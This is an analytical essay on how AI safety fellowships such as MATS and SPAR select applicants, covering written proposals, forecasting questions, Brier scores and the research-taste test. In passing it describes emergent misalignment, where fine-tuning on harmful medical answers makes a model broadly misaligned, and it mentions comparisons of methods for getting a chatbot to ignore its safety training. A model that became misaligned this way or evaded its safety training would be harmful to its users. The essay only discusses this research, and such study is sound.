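An applicant could offer to do exactly that and add that it would make interpretability more reliable. This would show the mentor that the applicant had read his stream description, but not why the applicant thinks ordinary probes fail, what the new method would be, or how close to the known directions it must get to count as a success.

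A better answer to the same prompt could be quite short:

> A box can move left only if the player stands on its right. In ordinary levels, a probe for "this box will move left" can therefore do well by detecting "the player will stand to the right of this box". I would train the same kind of probe only on cases where the player does stand there, with the player pushing the box in half of them and walking past in the other half. I would use your Sokoban network because we can check the probe against the directions you found by hand. For each direction, I would alter the network's activity in 500 new levels and count how often the box moves as predicted. For comparison, I would run the same test on a probe trained on the same number of ordinary cases. If the balanced probe closes most of the gap between the ordinary probe and your direction, I would try balanced data on a language model next.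 If it closes almost none of the gap, the player's position is not the main problem, and I would look at how we train probes instead. In the first week I would check that we can find 2,000 balanced cases, and stop if we can't.

This applicant tests the mentor's explanation before building on it. This keeps the study close to the mentor's interests without copying his suggestion, and it gives the applicant something useful to report whatever the result.

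The measurement also makes "most of the way" checkable. Suppose altering the hand-found direction moves the box as predicted in 80% of levels, compared with 30% for the ordinary probe's direction and 65% for the balanced probe's. The balanced probe has then closed (65 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 70%, of the gap. With 500 levels, the margin of error on each rate is about four percentage points, so a rise from 30% to 65% would be clear, while a rise from 30% to 34% could easily be chance.

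The same approach works for a question about evaluations. Megan Kinniment works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In MATS's *Megan Kinniment*, she says that models seem bad at judging their own solutions. She asks whether a benchmark in which models guess the score of an agent's attempt could replace running METR's full set of tasks.

A candidate who offers to build that benchmark is only repeating her question. A more specific proposal would be to take ten models METR has already scored on the full set, have each judge the same 200 attempts, and look for models that judge equally well but perform very differently. If there were a few such pairs, METR would have good reason to keep running the full set. If there were none, even among models trained in different ways, METR could try the cheaper judging test as an early check.

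One successful applicant in 2026 advised against proposing a mentor's own suggestions, which is sensible but too general. Sharkey said he would be excited if applicants chose a project from his list, and the economic disempowerment stream invited people to refine its outlines. In both cases, an applicant could start from the mentor's idea and show judgement in how they developed it.

### Two successful applicants with opposite lessons

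It's hard to tell how much a good proposal helps. Two people who received MATS offers wrote detailed accounts of applying, and they disagree.

| | Summer 2024 applicant | Autumn 2026 applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI safety work | A benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models; evaluations at METR | None on the CV |
| Written answers | To 13 mentors | To 9 streams: 14 questions, about 4,500 words |
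| Time on those answers | About 6 to 7 hours | 20 to 25 hours |
| Interview invitations | 12 | 1 |
| Offers | 5 | 1 |
| View of written answers | Less decisive than expected | Extremely important |

Only three of the 2024 applicant's 12 interview invitations came from the 13 mentors whose questions they had answered, a rate of 23%. MATS had 40 mentors in that round, so the other nine invitations came from at most 27 mentors, a rate of at least 33%. The applicant accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had skipped for lack of time, though they later chose another opportunity over MATS.

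The 2026 applicant joined OpenAI's safety stream. They got the sense from the interview that their essay was the main reason for the invitation.

Both accounts can be right, because the two applicants had such different CVs. In the 2024 interviews, mentors were most interested in the unlearning benchmark and the METR work. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. MATS had rejected that applicant in earlier rounds, and the applicant concluded that they had needed better safety research experience more than a longer list of mentors.

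The 2026 applicant had three papers in mathematics and automated planning and an internship at a well-known software company. A mentor could infer general ability from that record but learn almost nothing about the applicant's judgement in AI safety, so the essay had much more to add.

The 2024 applicant also spent much less time on the answers, logging roughly 35 minutes per mentor, not counting later follow-up questions, while the 2026 applicant spent over two hours on each stream. Answers written in half an hour are probably more alike, which would leave mentors relying on the CV.

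Mentors also differ in what they look for. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, an earlier call for applications, gave the same two main criteria as MATS did in 2025 (written answers and relevant research experience), but not how mentors weighed them against each other. In its 2026 analysis, MATS found that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI favoured software engineering and soft skills. A strong essay may make up for a thin CV in some streams but not in others.

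Even the offer from the mentor whose questions the applicant didn't answer is weaker evidence than it seems. In the winter 2026 round, MATS let every mentor see what applicants had written for other streams. If mentors could also do this in 2024, that mentor may have read the applicant's answers to other mentors' questions. Another applicant, who wrote about applying to seven programmes, received a work test from a MATS mentor they hadn't applied to.

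Chance also affects who gets an offer. If each of the 2026 applicant's nine essays had an independent one-in-nine chance of leading to an offer, the probability of nine rejections would be (8/9)⁹, or about 35%. With slightly worse luck, the same essays would have led to no offer, and the applicant might have had no reason to think that essays mattered. MATS accepted this applicant and Astra rejected them, while the applicant to seven programmes had the opposite result.

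Two successful applicants' accounts also can't show what the unsuccessful applicants did. Many of them may have had equally good proposals or equally strong CVs, and people who get no offers have less reason to publish an account. Neither writer could see the mentors' reasoning. In a fair test, mentors would grade the answers without seeing names or CVs, then check whether the grades predicted invitations among people with similar records.

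### How interviewers use the written idea

Most of the 2024 applicant's interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The most common subject was a question the mentor was planning to study, such as how to detect deception. The applicant suggested ideas, and the mentor asked follow-up questions to make them more concrete. The mentors didn't ask for formulas or use "tell me about a time when" questions. Some interviewers only invited questions about the project.

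The 2026 applicant had one 25-minute interview, which began with a short presentation on a paper sent the day before. The applicant had prepared for a long time and presented well, but was "caught a bit flat-footed" when the interviewer then asked about their written answer. The applicant to seven programmes was also unprepared in a Google DeepMind interview for Astra, when asked about a proposal they hadn't thought about in a while. Both still got offers, so discussing the written idea poorly for a few minutes doesn't necessarily rule a candidate out.

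An interviewer can learn things from such questions that written answers don't show. For example, a mentor discussing the Sokoban proposal might ask why a player would walk to the right of a box and then not push it. The reason is often that a wall blocks the box. The "balanced" probe could then succeed by detecting walls, which would defeat the purpose of the study.

An applicant who had worked the idea out might see the problem at once and suggest using only cases where the square to the left is free, while one who had borrowed the idea or had a language model write it would probably find the problem harder to fix. The mentor also sees whether the applicant defends the design too long or gives it up too soon. But how quickly someone answers depends partly on temperament, so a careful researcher who needs a day to find the wall problem may look worse than they are.

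Both applicants thought they had spent too long on their interviewers' earlier papers. The 2024 applicant had studied them closely, as if for a quiz, but there was none. The 2026 applicant called the reading "a huge waste of time" because the interviewer never mentioned the papers. Both concluded that researchers' interests change faster than their publications suggest.

Garriga-Alonso's stream descriptions show how quickly a mentor's interests can change. In the round when Sharkey asked for proposals, Garriga-Alonso wanted algorithms that detect the plans a network is considering. In the later description that contains the Sokoban suggestion, he writes that alignment of current models is basically solved. He lists experiments on how future models might be trained, then tools that help rival groups trust one another, and the Sokoban project last. Kinniment warns applicants that her interests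 may change before the cohort starts.

The 2024 applicant still found it useful to read up on broad topics such as adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail), and anyone who proposes a follow-up needs to know the original paper. For the interview itself, time is probably better spent reviewing the mentor's list of current projects and the applicant's own proposal than on more background reading.

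### The hours that written answers cost

MATS told applicants in autumn 2026 that a strong response usually takes 45 to 90 minutes. The successful applicant of that round estimated about two hours, much of it spent thinking of research ideas rather than writing, and suspected that people with more background in AI safety would be faster. Some questions take much longer. Jenner estimated that his two answers took about four hours in total, and MATS's *Program Overview* for summer 2024 warned that some mentors expected applicants to spend as much as ten hours on their problems.

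These answers account for only part of the time spent applying. The 2024 applicant logged 31 hours on MATS, and the 2026 applicant estimated 35 to 40. The person who applied to seven programmes spent about 61 hours, including 13 on MATS stream questions that led to no offer. In autumn 2026, applicants had roughly a week for the stream answers, and those on the empirical track also had about three hours of tests. That is a heavy load for anyone with a full-time job. One reviewer of such applications advises candidates to assume that readers will spend only a few minutes on a first look.

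Applicants therefore have to decide how many proposals to write. The 2026 applicant regretted applying to nine streams, especially writing roughly 1,000 words for a Meta stream that didn't much interest them. They recommend applying to three to five streams. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* has figures for the previous round, summer 2026.

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Listed by at least one stream | Average composite score |
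|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 5.5% | 1.29 |
| 3–5 | 246 | 18.7% | 1.37 |
| 6–10 | 292 | 17.5% | 2.07 |
| 11–15 | 142 | 26.8% | 2.32 |
| 16–20 | 78 | 29.5% | 2.67 |
| Over 20 | 82 | 23.2% | 2.51 |

In MATS's own model, the number of streams applied to was a stronger predictor than the composite score, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.19 when both were put on the same scale. This doesn't support MATS's conclusion that applying widely helps little once the composite score is taken into account.

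This doesn't prove that sending more applications works, because people with more relevant experience find more streams worth applying to. The model also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, which drops when an applicant writes more of them. People who applied to six to ten streams had much higher composites than those who applied to three to five, but streams listed them no more often. That fits the 2026 applicant's advice, although the composite measures empirical skills and may be too low for policy applicants.

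SPAR recommends the opposite, applying to many projects. Its *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The extra applications seem to have added less than the first ones. If people in the first group sent 1.5 applications on average, each application had about a 9% chance. Eight independent applications with that chance would lead to at least one place 53% of the time, well above the 33% that SPAR saw.

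The later answers may have been rushed, or the same weakness may have put off every mentor who read them. Competition also varied, from five applications for the least popular project that season to 249 for the most popular. Choosing a less crowded project may have improved an applicant's chances more than writing another essay.

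## Predicting the result of an experiment

Mentors who read a proposal have to guess whether the study would work. They can avoid guessing by describing an experiment that somebody has already run and asking applicants to predict what happened and why. The answer is known, so at least part of the mark doesn't depend on the mentor's opinion.

Researchers need the same skill in their own work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a test of research taste in AI systems, that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can save the computing time for experiments with uncertain results. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies this idea to safety. If developers could tell from the training data that a model would be misaligned, they could change the data before training.

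Fellowships seem to rarely ask applicants to predict an experiment's result, or at least rarely publish such questions. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an account of the summer 2024 round, lists questions about past experience, follow-up research and alignment concepts, and a coding experiment, but no prediction questions. MATS's *Summer 2026* mentions work tests without giving their content, though the research-taste test had applicants generate and order hypotheses. At SPAR, mentors decide "what to ask in the application", so some may ask for predictions in questions that never become public.

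Written out in full, the invented medical-advice example might read:

> A team trains a chat model on 6,000 medical questions, each paired with a confident but harmful answer. The team then asks the model 200 questions unrelated to medicine. Will more than 5% of the answers be harmful? Give a probability and explain your reasoning in 150 words.

### How little one answer reveals

Suppose one applicant predicts yes-or-no results correctly 60% of the time, while another flips a coin. A mentor who can't tell which is which gives each a 50% chance of being the skilled one. If one of them answers a question correctly, that applicant's chance rises only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Even over ten questions, the coin-flipper gets the higher score about a quarter of the time.

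To separate them reliably, a programme needs a pass mark that, say, 80% of skilled applicants would reach but only 5% of coin-flippers would. Over n questions, a coin-flipper's share of right answers varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or 0.5/√n. A skilled applicant's share varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/n), or about 0.49/√n.

In a normal distribution, 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and 80% are above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The pass mark has to sit at both points at once:

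0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.6 − 0.842 × 0.49/√n

This gives √n = (0.823 + 0.413)/0.1, or about 12.35, so n is about 153. The pass mark is about 87 right answers.

It would take about 37 questions to distinguish an applicant who is right 70% of the time from someone flipping a coin. But mentors mostly need to compare applicants with each other, and distinguishing an applicant who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time would take roughly 1,200 questions each at the same statistical error rates.

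The researchers who made predictions for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took about nine minutes on each one. At that pace, 153 questions would take 23 hours, which is too long for any fellowship application.

### Asking for probabilities

A programme can learn more from each question by asking candidates how likely a result is. The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. For each question, the marker counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

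Suppose three applicants forecast the results of the same four experiments, and the answer is yes for the first three and no for the last.

| Applicant | Forecasts | Predictions on the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 3 of 4 | 0.21 |
| B | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 3 of 4 | 0.19 |
| C | 90%, 80%, 70%, 55% | 3 of 4 | 0.11 |

For A, the calculation is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81)/4. A's score is much worse because A was confident about the last experiment. C does best because C was least sure about the one that failed. For an applicant who says 60% every time, the score adds nothing to a count of right answers.

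On average, the Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. Someone who believes a result is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%. But admitting only the top few scorers changes the incentive. On five such questions, an applicant who says 100% each time has a 17% chance of a perfect score, while an honest applicant can't do better than 0.09. Exaggeration may therefore be the best strategy for someone competing against hundreds of others. Programmes can reduce the temptation by making the score a small part of the total.

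### How often experts are right

Wen and colleagues ran the closest test of experts in AI research. They described two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked them which had performed better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the pairs from conference papers and dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

For the comparison with people, they chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The AI system was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching older papers.

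| Predictor | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts as a group did no better than chance. The 60% isn't much evidence of skill either, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after marking the answers. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

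The experts didn't agree much with each other. On average, each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, so even five people flipping coins would side with their majority 69% of the time. Colleagues' consensus would therefore be a poor substitute for a known result when a mentor is scoring candidates' answers.

These 45 pairs were harder than most, though. The system scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585, so experts might also have done better there. With only 45 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 or 15 percentage points, and the system led the majority vote by seven pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52% on the full set. This suggests the skill comes partly from seeing many results, and few fellowship applicants have had the chance to do that.

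Experts seem to do much worse in *SciPredict* (2026), but its questions had a different format. It covers 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers published after March 2025. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 32% asked for a written answer, which a language model marked against an expert's rubric, and 28% asked for a number that had to fall within a range set by experts. Someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score only 10% to 13%.

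Specialists in the relevant subfields scored about 20%, and 15 language models, none newer than late 2025, scored between 14% and 26%. The specialists did somewhat better than guessing. Their lower score doesn't mean they were worse than the experts who got 48.9% on two-way choices, where guessing gets 50% on average.

The specialists were good at judging which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and got about 5% right where they thought prediction impossible and about 80% right where they thought it very feasible. The models' ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy. This is a good reason for a fellowship to ask applicants how confident they are in their answers. A mentor could also describe ten experiments and let applicants choose the three whose results they feel most able to predict.

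Experts can also miss a major result in AI safety. Training a language model on narrowly harmful examples can make it give stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, whose team discovered it, told 80,000 Hours that when they asked people to predict the result without revealing that it was surprising, people didn't expect it. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts failed to predict the effect in a pre-registered survey (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance), which was probably the survey Evans described. A mentor who had screened applicants before publication by asking them to predict this result would have turned away many capable people.

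### Newer models and noisy answers

Language models have improved at this task since those comparisons. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. The task was probably easier than choosing between two published methods, because half the changes were meant to make the score worse. The researchers didn't test humans, so we don't know whether experts would do as well.

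Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. For GPT-6 Astra, R², which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely predictions track results, was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. If people's accuracy varies similarly, an applicant who does well on a question about interpretability may do no better than chance on one about evaluations.

The "true answer" can also vary between runs of the same experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, then repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. On their error scale, predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.608. Someone who knew each experiment's true average would still have had an error of at least 0.211 because of the variation between runs.

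Mentors can reduce this problem by choosing experiments with large effects that appear in repeated runs. They also need to specify the experiment's settings. When Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result, and some of the exceptions were vague ideas that the models had interpreted differently. But the clearest effects are often obvious or well known, so a fair question may be hard to find.

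### What the written reasoning adds

The explanation lets a mentor assess more than luck. Two applicants might answer the medical-advice question like this:

> 80%. Bad training data makes a model worse, so the damage will spread to other subjects.

> I put the probability at 65%. The model could learn to be harmful only about medicine or become harmful in general. Both fit the training data, and the general change may be easier to learn. If so, mixing in good answers about law and cooking should keep its answers on other subjects harmless while the medical answers stay bad. I would be less confident if the 5% came from a single training run.

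If the answer is yes, the first applicant gets the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.12. But the second applicant has given a cause, and it is close to the explanation in the literature. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow behaviour but that the general one is more stable and efficient. The second applicant has also predicted the result of a different experiment. The mentor can check that prediction if the team ran the experiment, although two predictions from the same theory tend to be right or wrong together.

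The remark about a single run also deserves credit. Jaffe and Sherburn found that their strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

Marking the explanation depends on the grader's opinion, which using a question with a known answer was meant to avoid. Mentors who know the outcome may also find the reasons for the correct prediction more convincing than they would have before seeing it. A colleague who hasn't seen the result could mark the explanations first, with the probabilities hidden, and the mentor could then score the forecasts.

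### Applicants who already know the result

Emergent misalignment is now well known in AI safety, so the medical-advice question would mostly test whether candidates had read about it. A newcomer with good judgement might say 30% and score lower than someone who had only seen the headline.

Asking applicants whether they already know the result is a weak safeguard. Wen and colleagues asked their experts, and discarded three of 225 predictions because the expert had read about both methods. Those experts had little reason to lie, but applicants competing for a place have a reason to. *SciPredict* tested models on papers newer than their training data, with web search switched off, but a fellowship can't do the same with applicants who answer at home.

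Unpublished experiments are a better remedy. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 pairs from an unpublished set of projects, and it got 63.6% right. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, so a programme could hardly commission 153 new experiments for its applicants. But it could use results its mentors already have, including null results.

Questions about experiments with null results are especially useful because researchers tend to publish surprising or positive findings. Applicants who recognise that a question comes from a paper can guess that something interesting happened, even if they know nothing about the subject. If half the experiments had no effect, that guess would be wrong half the time.

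Secrecy doesn't last, since applicants can pass questions on and a mentor's former students may remember the results. It also doesn't stop applicants from asking a language model for a forecast. A mentor with no suitable unpublished work could change one condition of a famous experiment, such as by making half the medical answers good, and run the new version before setting the question. Applicants who know the original would still have an advantage but would have to work out whether the change mattered.

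## Choosing hypotheses in a fictional scenario: the 2026 MATS test

In its summer 2026 round, MATS used a research-taste test that presented a fictional scenario about nanobots and asked applicants to evaluate a possible research direction within it. Because the research was made up, no applicant could already know the result from reading a paper.

The test was aimed at "knowing which experiments are worth running", which MATS says it wants from fellows on its empirical track. Each empirical stream could decide whether to use the test, and many did. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 394 of the 791 empirical applicants at the stream stage, about half, took it. MATS had complete scores for 393 of them. Each received a score for each of the test's two parts, as well as a final score and a grade.

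### What applicants had to do

MATS's analysis describes the nanobot exercise only briefly. The applicant who joined OpenAI's safety stream took the next version, in autumn 2026. It lasted about an hour and a half and used a fictional scenario related to AI. Most of the work was coming up with hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to do first. The applicant thought it was mainly meant to test whether people could reason well without becoming overconfident or reading too much into irrelevant details. They didn't think they could have prepared for it, and MATS never told them their score.

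In an invented example of such a task, a hospital uses nanobots to clear blocked arteries. In one week, engineers update the bots' software, a new supplier delivers a batch of bots, and the control room moves to another floor. The bots then start leaving some blockages untouched. The applicant has to suggest causes and say what to check first.

Suppose the applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that the software is the cause, 30% that it is a faulty batch, 15% that it is a drug that hides blockages in some patients, and 5% that it is something they haven't thought of. They ignore the control room. Testing the old software would take 24 hours of work, checking the batch records would take one hour, and checking prescriptions would take two. Each check shows for certain whether its cause is correct, and the team stops when it finds the cause.

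The best order comes from dividing each cause's probability by the time it takes to check and starting with the highest result. Here that means checking the batch first, then the prescriptions, then the software, which takes an average of 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.55 × 24 = 15.6 hours. Many people would start with the software because it is the most likely cause, but checking it first, then the batch, then the prescriptions takes an average of 24 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 24.9 hours.

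Applicants wouldn't need the arithmetic to do well. Someone who wrote "the software is my best guess, but the batch records take an hour to check, so I'd look there first" would have shown the same judgement without knowing anything about AI safety.

### What an invented setting can't remove

Because the scenario is fictional, applicants can't recall a standard explanation for the nanobots, whereas a regular reader of alignment forums could recall the standard objection to debate or the result of training a model on bad medical advice. Newcomers and insiders work from the same few paragraphs. This suits MATS, which tells applicants in its *Frequently asked questions* that they don't need prior AI safety experience.

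But people with research training keep their advantage. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) had specialists in a topic and researchers from other areas of psychology design and interpret experiments. Both groups used many skills that didn't depend on the topic, and bright, motivated undergraduates lacked many of these skills. In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen recorded people thinking aloud as they designed an experiment in an area they didn't know. The experts still broke the problem into parts.

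A chemist with a doctorate who has never read about AI risk would therefore probably do well on the nanobot test, and better than an equally able person who has never run an experiment. A fellowship may be happy to favor research experience, but it shouldn't treat the score as a measure of untrained talent.

Some knowledge of the field may help too. Nanobots often appear in writing about AI risk, and *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that builds lethal nanomachines. Someone who has read it may be quicker to suggest that the machines are pursuing a goal of their own, and a grader from the same community may find that hypothesis more interesting than a mundane one such as a flat battery. The autumn scenario was about AI, so applicants who had worked with language models probably found it easier to think of plausible causes.

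Setting the test outside the research field also has a drawback, because researchers judge experiments partly by remembering which similar ones failed. If a mentor mostly needs someone with good instincts about interpretability, a test about nanobots may miss much of what matters.

### How well the scores predicted mentors' choices

The better an applicant's grade, the more likely a stream was to list them.

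| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Drew interest from a stream | Listed by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |

The other 24 people received the grade "Cheated" for misusing AI tools. The difference of 35 percentage points between the top and bottom grades has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between "Meets" and "Near" is only seven points, with a margin of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

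Grades still mattered after a stream had shown interest in an applicant. Among applicants who had drawn interest, streams listed 62% of those graded "Exceeds" and 29% of those graded "Below". Interviewers may have noticed the same quality that the test measures, or they may have looked at the grade again before making their lists.

However, the scores of listed and unlisted applicants overlapped a great deal. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives averages of 54.2 for listed applicants and 50.4 for unlisted ones. A quarter of the unlisted applicants scored above 55.2, higher than the typical listed applicant, and a quarter of the listed applicants scored below 49.9, lower than the typical unlisted applicant.

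The test's AUC was 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694), where 0.5 is chance. This includes the 24 people graded "Cheated", who probably lower the figure because they had high scores but streams rarely listed them.

### Comparing the test with the composite

The composite, an elaborate score built from applicants' records, had an AUC of 0.624 on the same people, so the test predicted mentors' choices about as well. The comparison is a little unfair to the composite because MATS had already filtered these people on it, but not on the test.

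The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.03, so a mentor could have predicted almost nothing about an applicant's test result from the composite. This is odd if research training helps with such tasks, because research skills make up half the composite. The earlier filter may have lowered the correlation by removing most applicants with weak records. It's also possible that scoring a CV with a rubric measures research experience but not how well someone chooses between hypotheses.

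The graders' marks predicted which applicants mentors chose, which random marks wouldn't normally do. Random grading therefore probably doesn't explain the marks' near-zero correlation with the composite.

Two predictors unrelated to each other should work better together than either does alone. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* measured the improvement.

| Score | AUC alone | AUC with the composite | Gain over the composite |
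|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.634 | 0.669 | 0.045 |
| Part 1 | 0.634 | 0.676 | 0.051 |
| Part 2 | 0.607 | 0.655 | 0.031 |

The 95% interval for the whole test's gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the data don't rule out a gain of zero. The intervals for the separate parts also include zero.

A rough calculation shows that the gain is about as large as it could be. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

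AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the gap between the averages of listed and unlisted applicants, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUC of 0.634 corresponds to a gap of 0.48, and 0.624 to a gap of 0.45. For two unrelated scores, the best combination has a gap of √(0.48² + 0.45²), or 0.66, which gives an AUC of 0.68. MATS found 0.669.

MATS concludes that no extra signal substantially improves on the composite, which already provides most of the predictive power. That seems too dismissive of this test, because the two scores barely agreed, so the composite wasn't already capturing what the test measured. Adding the coding test to the composite raised the AUC by only 0.011 in a larger group of 676 applicants.

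Still, the practical gain is modest. If one listed and one unlisted applicant are picked at random, the listed one ranks higher about 67 times in 100 with the test, compared with 62 without it. If the summer version took as long as the autumn one, 394 people spent a total of nearly 600 hours on it.

### Whether one part would be enough

Scores on the two parts had a rank correlation of 0.64. MATS suggests treating parts as duplicates if the correlation is above 0.7 and keeping both if it is below 0.5, so this result falls between the two thresholds. In one written conclusion, MATS says the overlap isn't enough to drop a part outright, but in another it proposes considering doing so. In its summary, MATS recommends cutting the test to one part.

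Part 1 alone predicted mentors' lists as well as the whole test did, but shortening a test makes its scores less reliable. Reliability here means how closely an applicant's score would match their score on a similar test, with 1 as a perfect match. If both parts measure the same thing equally well, the usual estimate of reliability is 0.64 for one part and 2 × 0.64/(1 + 0.64), or 0.78, for the whole test. The true figure for the whole test may be lower, because an applicant who misunderstood the scenario would have done badly on both parts.

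The drop matters more if the programme uses the score to reject people than if mentors consider the score alongside other evidence. MATS could also keep two parts but set them in different fictional worlds, so that one misreading wouldn't affect both.

### Mentors may have seen the scores

All these results are about which applicants mentors chose, and mentors probably knew the scores at the time. MATS says they could see the language model's advice about each applicant. To explain why streams rarely listed people graded "Cheated", MATS writes that streams "looked past the score", which implies that they had it. Streams that opted into the test presumably wanted to read the results.

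If mentors relied on the scores, the AUC partly measures their trust in the test. Suppose MATS had given each applicant a random number and told mentors that it measured research taste. Mentors who believed this would have listed more people with high numbers, so even random numbers would have predicted their choices.

MATS could check how much this matters by looking separately at the streams that didn't use the test. If high scorers also did better with those mentors, who never saw their scores, trust in the test couldn't explain it. The published figures combine both kinds of stream, because they count an applicant as listed if any stream listed them.

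People who took the test also had a higher average composite than those who didn't (2.68 compared with 2.25), and streams listed a larger share of them (26% compared with 11%). This doesn't mean taking the test helped, because takers had stronger records and may also have applied to more streams, which would have made them more likely both to encounter the test and to be listed.

This gap doesn't support MATS's conclusion that the test's AUC overstates how well it would work for everyone, because the AUC compares takers only with other takers, and their composites were almost unrelated to their test scores. A better reason for caution is that the streams chose whether to use the test. Mentors who opted in probably care more than others about how applicants pick hypotheses, so the scores might predict less in streams that mainly want fast engineers.

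An outcome that didn't depend on mentors' impressions would be more convincing. MATS had one, though it measured research engineering rather than research taste. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* uses marks from a five-hour task that Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream set independently of MATS's rubrics. It compares those marks with the composite and the coding test, but not with the research-taste test. With only 87 people, that comparison could have revealed a strong connection but not a weak one.

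### The policy writing test

MATS also gave a writing test to 82 applicants in policy and governance. A language model seems to have marked it, since each response has a generated rationale attached. Streams listed 16 of these applicants.

| | Applicants | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by at least one stream | 16 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Not listed | 66 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The table in MATS shows no difference in scores, but the written takeaway is that listed applicants scored "visibly higher". MATS reports an AUC of 0.533 for the test, barely better than chance, with an interval from 0.378 to 0.685.

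That interval is wide enough to include the research-taste test's 0.634, so the policy test may be useless or just as good as the nanobot test. Estimating its AUC as precisely as MATS did for the research-taste test would require about six times as many takers, or roughly 500. That would take several rounds, because fewer than 600 people applied to the two policy and governance tracks in the whole round, and most of them never reached a stream.

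Among the 423 applicants whom MATS reviewed for policy and governance, the research-skills rating predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.790, and the analytical communication rating did so with an AUC of 0.664. Those figures partly reflect the earlier filter, so they aren't directly comparable with the writing test's, but they suggest that applicants' records mattered a great deal. Streams listed none of the 91 people with low research-skills ratings, so there is no sign that good writing made up for a thin record.

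A writing test may also add less in policy than a hypothesis test does in empirical work, because policy mentors can already judge applicants' prose and arguments from their answers to the mentors' own questions. MATS recommends keeping the test for now but calls its future the biggest open question about the policy process. Giving the score much weight is hard to justify without better results from a larger group.

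### From optional test to early hurdle

MATS's analysis recommended making the research-taste test compulsory or choosing more deliberately who takes it. In autumn 2026, MATS seems to have given it to empirical applicants generally, along with a coding test about writing evaluations of language models' output. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream thought their coding score was near the bottom of the range and still got an offer, so the coding test, at least, was not a strict cut-off.

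In the winter 2027 round, the empirical tests come before stream selection, and only applicants who advance can write to mentors. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. MATS also added a 20-minute test of numerical, probability and spatial reasoning to the general application. Like the nanobot test, it requires no knowledge of AI safety, but it is closer to a general aptitude test because applicants don't have to decide what is worth investigating.

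The summer figures give a rough idea of whom an early cut-off would exclude. If MATS had removed everyone graded "Below expectations", it would have excluded 50 applicants, including six whom streams later listed. Removing those graded "Near expectations" as well would have excluded 141 people, including 25 whom streams listed, or about a quarter of all the listed applicants who took the test.

An early cut-off also makes the test harder to evaluate, because mentors never see the people it removes. MATS could solve this by letting a small random sample of low scorers through to the streams and hiding everyone's scores from mentors until they had made their lists.

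## Ranking AI risks against a reference order

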